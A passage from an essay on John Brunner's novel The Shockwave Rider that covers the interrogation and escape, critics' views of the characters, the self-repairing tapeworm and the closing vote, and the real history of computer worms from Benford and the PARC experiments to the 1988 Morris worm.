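According to Codina, Freeman must find out everything about the missing six years and persuade Haflinger that the government's approach is the only workable one. Haflinger, in turn, deliberately steers the conversation towards subjects that will lead an intelligent man to start questioning his own beliefs. Black Gate compares their exchanges to fencing, with each man hoping to win the other over. Although Haflinger is strapped to a chair, he has already heard and rejected the case for Tarnover, while Freeman may never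 have had to defend it to someone who knew the place so well.

Freeman wavers for weeks, and then his superiors lose patience. The interrogation hasn't produced a way to shut down the tapeworm that protects Hearing Aid, so they seize Kate against Freeman's wishes and tell him to use her as leverage against Haflinger. Codina thinks Freeman's convictions, already weak, collapse completely at this point. The order almost perfectly fits Haflinger's definition of evil, since it treats Kate as a tool for getting information out of someone else. Haflinger's arguments prepared Freeman to see this, but they might not have been enough without the order.

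Freeman gives Haflinger a code and access to a computer, then disappears. Haflinger uses the code to assume the identity of an Army major, with Kate as his prisoner, and they leave Tarnover together. Freeman's superior, Ralph Hartz of the Bureau of Data Processing, loses his career over the escape. The new codes should be cancelled at once, but Hartz's superiors refuse because the government has only just replaced the old ones.

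### Are the characters convincing?

In a June 1975 review for *Galaxy* magazine, the science fiction writer Spider Robinson found the novel's message "incisive and timely" and some sections brilliant, but he thought that the story limped and that many of the characters, including the main antagonists, were "cut from cardboard". Black Gate largely agrees about the characters, listing a coldhearted government operative, a wise small-town politician and a girl who shows the hero the truth about his own heart, but it makes exceptions for Haflinger and Freeman. Lawie, however, finds the characters as "rounded and believable" as their society.

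Robinson is right about Hartz, who does little except apply pressure. He is less convincing if he means Freeman, who starts as Haflinger's main opponent and gradually changes his mind for reasons readers can follow. Freeman is a large exception because his conversations with Haflinger take up so much of the book.

Walton's objections in Reactor are more serious, because they concern the people Brunner wants readers to like. She finds it hard to identify with Haflinger through all his changes of identity, and thinks he is "a jerk" whom Brunner seems to admire. She also dislikes Kate, who she says is a "magical girl" and does nothing to acquire or demonstrate wisdom. A LibraryThing reviewer disagrees, and considers the novel's women as fully formed as its men.

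Walton overstates her case a little. Kate demonstrates her wisdom when she sees through Sandy Locke, and her promise to her father shows a loyalty few people in this society have. But Brunner never explains where the wisdom comes from, and he mostly uses it for Haflinger's benefit.

Walton also complains that Haflinger hits Kate and she forgives him. One of her readers, commenting as stevenhalter, replies that Haflinger "isn't really himself" when readers meet him. On this reading, hitting her shocks him out of his layers of deceit and back into being Nick Haflinger, and he knows it was wrong. This fits the plot fairly well, since he leaves Precipice in remorse and soon stops hiding. But it doesn't explain why Kate forgives him, and it makes her injury a step in his recovery, which by Haflinger's own definition comes uncomfortably close to treating her as a thing.

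## How does the ending force secrets into the open, and does it solve the problem?

After escaping from Tarnover, Haflinger and Kate travel around the country for several months, with help from academics connected to Precipice. Meanwhile, Haflinger prepares a tapeworm that will publish the government's secrets. It is the last and largest of several tapeworms in the novel.

### How a tapeworm works

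Brunner named his tapeworm programs after the parasite, which has a head and a long chain of segments that can each produce more worms after breaking off. The programs also have a head and a chain of segments, and each segment is a piece of code with its own effect on the databases it reaches, such as making an accusation.

The final worm can also repair itself. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) quotes Haflinger's explanation. If someone disables a segment, a copy remains in storage at another station on the data-net. The worm then divides, sends a duplicate head to collect the copy, and puts it back in the right place. To kill the worm, an opponent would have to find the stored copies as well as the working segments.

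The tapeworms that shield Hearing Aid are instead meant to deter attack. Precipice's original one would scramble traffic on the data-net if anyone tried to disable it. But while Haflinger was at Ground to Space Industries, he noticed that someone was making enormous backups of data, as if expecting the network to fail. He later realised that a government with good backups could let the worm do its damage and then recover. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he says killing it would mean losing "thirty or forty billion bits of data". That is about four or five gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick today but was a huge amount in 1975.

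Haflinger calls his replacement a "phage", after the viruses that destroy bacteria. Nobody can remove it without dismantling the whole network.

The final worm is just as hard to kill, but it grows by collecting data. In another passage that Shoch and Hupp quote, an alarmed subordinate tells a Mr. Sullivan that it is "the exact inverse of a phage", because it absorbs data instead of wiping it. It has already passed a billion bits, and the subordinate knows that such a worm is supposed to be impossible. Haflinger no longer knows exactly what it contains, since it keeps adding material from places he "never dared guess existed". Brunner presents it as a program that applies Haflinger's rules to far more material than he has read, not as a mind.

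### From the release to the vote

Gary Zacharias (2019) writes that Haflinger wants a crisis big enough to disrupt everyone's settled lives. When he activates the worm, anyone on the data-net can read about the genetic experiments, the bribes corporations paid and the crimes senior officials concealed. According to Codina, people also learn that Anti-Trauma's treatment causes more problems and that 41 per cent of the government's budget is waste or corruption.

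The worm also sends the details of each official's crime to the people that crime harmed most. This is sensible, because a public archive mainly helps people who already know what to look for. Parents who trusted Anti-Trauma might never have thought to search for its failures.

The government responds by sending a single aircraft from a nearby Air Force base to destroy Precipice with a nuclear weapon. Black Gate says that the novel's world powers have carried out nuclear disarmament, so the government has apparently kept at least one bomb. The attack also bears out Haflinger's claim, quoted by Codina, that governments' power has always depended on the threat that "if you don't obey we'll kill you".

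A warning reaches Haflinger through Hearing Aid, unlike the one Kate cut off before the gangs' raid. He breaks into the military's computers and forges an order that turns the plane back just before it reaches the town. Acting on the warning seems to bend Hearing Aid's rules, although someone who calls to save a town presumably wants its people to act.

Americans then vote over the data-net on two propositions, which Goldman reproduces. The first states that this is a rich planet, so poverty and hunger are unworthy of it, and "since we can abolish them ...". The second states that humans are a civilised species, so nobody may gain "illicit advantage" from the fact that "we together know more than one of us can know".

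Codina quotes the novel's explanation of what these would mean in practice. Under the first, nobody would get a wall-sized television while anyone was homeless, or a cruise around the world by airship while people were dying of curable diseases. The second sounds like a rule about secrets, but it would also introduce a new pay scale. Haflinger tells Kate that the scale rates every occupation on three things:

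- the special training or uncommon talent it needs
- its drawbacks, such as dirty conditions or unpredictable hours
- how indispensable it is to society.

A doctor would score well for training and importance, but would reach the top pay bracket only by agreeing to help with emergencies. A refuse collector would score low for training and well on the other two. People in advertising would score zero on all three and pay tax at 90 per cent. The worm would help run the new system by looking for illegal income, freezing criminals' accounts and sending credit to people in need.

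Brunner doesn't give the result of the vote. The last line of the novel is a question to the reader: "Well—how did you vote?"

### How open is the ending?

In Goldman's account, the worm releases selected secret material, and Haflinger leaves the larger step to the voters. Some plot summaries say that the worm ends all secrecy, but the details in Codina's review support Goldman. People can look up information about breaches of the law or of regulations, in areas such as public health, pollution, business, corruption and tax. That covers a great deal, but it leaves out most of what people might want to keep private.

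Goldman thinks the question of whether to trust everybody with all knowledge is too large for Haflinger to settle. The heroes of *Stand on Zanzibar* and *The Sheep Look Up* take the decisive step themselves, but Haflinger stops and asks the country. Goldman therefore thinks the novel ends with "mankind at the crossroads". If people reject the propositions, he says, unlimited access to information would be too dangerous and their society would be better off as it is.

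The voters can't keep things as they are. By the time they vote, the government's crimes are public, the victims know who harmed them, and the worm will last as long as the data-net does. A "no" vote could prevent the new pay scale, but it couldn't make the files secret again. Goldman is right that Brunner leaves the result open, but the voters have less to decide than he suggests.

Others see a plainly happy ending. Zacharias says the book, unlike Brunner's other dystopias, ends on a positive note. A commenter on Walton's essay at Reactor calls it the only one of the four novels with an unambiguously positive outcome, with the world saved and on the edge of utopia. The ending can be read this way even though the vote is uncounted, because the rulers have just tried to bomb one of their own towns and few readers would probably vote to keep their system.

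Several reviewers think Haflinger wins too easily. Walton finds the ending "too slick". Black Gate calls it "impossibly happy and upbeat", rushed, and unexciting despite the threat of a nuclear attack. Clegg (2016) also finds it a little too neat, and fears that "the bad guys would almost certainly have won".

Clegg's objection is the most serious because it concerns whether the plan would work. The rulers can't remove the worm without destroying the data-net, but that protects the worm only if they value the network more than their secrets. People who would drop a nuclear weapon on California might well sacrifice the network, especially as they have been making backups. The attack also ends conveniently with one forged order, when a suspicious commander could send another plane.

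Still, the forged order fits the rest of the novel. Officers believe what they read on their computers, just as employers believed the records that Haflinger wrote about himself. Brunner also had a recent example of disclosure bringing down a government. In August 1974, Nixon resigned within days of releasing a tape that showed him trying to obstruct the Watergate investigation. But reporters, courts and Congress had worked for two years to get that far, and Brunner's America doesn't seem to have institutions that could do the same, so the worm and the vote have to do all of that work.

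### Who controls the worm?

Codina, writing for libertarians, thinks the new society would be as restrictive as the old one, with a different elite. He expects the pay scale to require a huge bureaucracy, whose members would judge their own jobs difficult and indispensable. He also expects advertising executives to lobby for better scores, and the FBI agents who captured Haflinger to score well automatically because they are public servants.

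Even readers who aren't libertarians can see the problem, since somebody has to decide how indispensable a job is. Codina may be wrong about the size of the bureaucracy, because the network would do much of the work. But that could make things worse for someone with an unfair score, who might find no official to complain to. Codina also says that the ending lacks imagination and that he would have preferred a radically new form of government. That complaint is strange, because a plan to have a computer program collect illegal money and distribute credit is already radical.

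Haflinger, whom nobody elected, publishes the secrets before asking the public. The ballot also attaches detailed policies to statements that are hard to oppose. Someone who wants to stop officials from profiting from secret files but thinks a 90 per cent tax on advertisers is absurd cannot vote for one without the other.

The vote count is another problem, because the votes travel over the data-net, where Haflinger has spent six years forging records. Nothing suggests that he would cheat, but a voter who suspected him would have trouble checking. Haflinger has complained about closed files, yet he has given people a program that neither he nor anyone else can fully inspect.

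The power to freeze accounts is particularly worrying. The final worm has better evidence than Fluckner's tapeworm had against the church, but official records contain mistakes, as the 1973 committee warned. Someone whose account the worm froze by mistake would be in much the same position as someone whose code an enemy had devalued.

Haflinger has a good reason for making a worm that he can't stop. If he could switch it off, his enemies would have a strong motive to seize Kate again, as they did over the worm that protects Hearing Aid. But this argument is strong only while the old rulers are in power. Haflinger could have designed the worm to shut down if the public voted for that, and put the question on the ballot as a third proposition.

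### What happens to Hearing Aid's secrets?

Haflinger writes one worm to keep telephone calls secret and another to expose what powerful people have hidden. The wording of the second proposition partly reconciles the two, because it forbids gaining an illicit advantage from knowledge but not secrecy itself. An official who hides a bribe gains an advantage by doing so, whereas a lonely person who calls Hearing Aid gains no advantage over anyone by keeping the call private.

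Other calls are harder to classify. Codina says the government hates Hearing Aid because it rightly suspects that many callers are revealing secret information. Suppose an employee of Anti-Trauma calls to confess what the company has done to children. Parents have a strong claim to know, but the caller has been promised confidentiality. The best solution would be to publish the company's own records and keep the call private. The worm would have to distinguish between the two, and Haflinger can't be sure it will, because he no longer knows everything it has taken in.

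Codina also worries about people who have been quietly resisting a corrupt state. The worm spares victims, but it exposes anyone who has broken the tax laws or other regulations, whatever their reasons. Some would be ordinary cheats, but others might have refused to pay for Tarnover and would be listed alongside the officials who ran it.

### Worms outside the novel

Brunner may have got the basic idea from a 1969 conversation with Greg Benford, who says they discussed computer viruses. In Communications of the ACM's *Future Tense*, Benford describes his experiment that year at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California. He wrote a few lines of code that attached themselves to programs on their way to a particular terminal. By the next day they had spread to a lot of unrelated code. In a longer account that the science fiction news site File 770 reproduces, he says he stopped the spread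 by sending a message warning people about the lines.

Benford certainly had the idea before Brunner's novel came out. *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, quotes his story "The Scarred Man" from the May 1970 issue of *Venture*, in which a character has a program called VIRUS. Some of the other details are doubtful. Benford says he used the ARPANET, the military research network, but it carried its first message only at the end of October 1969, and Livermore wasn't one of its first four sites. He may have misremembered the date or the network. His account of the conversation with Brunner also depends on his memory.

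Even if Benford's account is right, Brunner changed the idea considerably. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and needs them to run, while a worm can run and spread independently. By this definition, Benford wrote a virus. Spafford says Brunner was apparently the first to describe a worm, and that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) took the name from him.

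Those researchers, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, thank a colleague, S. Weyer, for pointing out that the novel was relevant to their experiments. Lawrence Stewart wrote in a 2019 message to the Unix history mailing list that he might have been the fan who told them, and that Brunner once visited PARC. The acknowledgement to Weyer is better evidence, since Shoch and Hupp wrote it at the time.

Shoch and Hupp wanted to use computers that would otherwise sit idle, especially at night. PARC had over 100 Alto computers on one local network. They built worms whose segments each ran on a different Alto and regularly sent reports to the others. If one segment stopped reporting, the rest treated it as dead and selected one machine to find a replacement. That machine queried other computers in turn until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm.

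This is close to Brunner's description of a worm that replaces its missing parts, but the PARC worms couldn't take over a computer that was running something else. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for writing to disks so that nobody would lose files. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people, and a third tested the network's connections on as many as 120 machines.

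One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed computers. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted. They couldn't tell which machines were still running it, and some were in locked rooms. They had built in an emergency stop in case something like this happened, so they sent a special packet over the network that halted every worm. This left 100 crashed machines around the building. They later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shut down any worm that grew too large.

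At PARC, a copy of a worm became corrupted by accident, without any attacker. If the same thing happened to a copy of Haflinger's worm, it could freeze the wrong people's accounts across the continent, and nobody could send a packet to stop it.

A much larger accident followed on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread to thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. According to Spafford, researchers at Berkeley found initial steps to halt it in less than twelve hours, and by the following evening others at Purdue had found a simple way to stop it.

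Markoff (1988), in *The Computer Jam*, reports that Morris meant the program to be harmless. It was supposed to check whether each computer already had a copy and, if so, leave it alone. Morris feared that someone would defeat the worm by faking the presence of a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in ten. This was far too often, and it caused most of the damage, as computers stalled under hundreds or thousands of copies.
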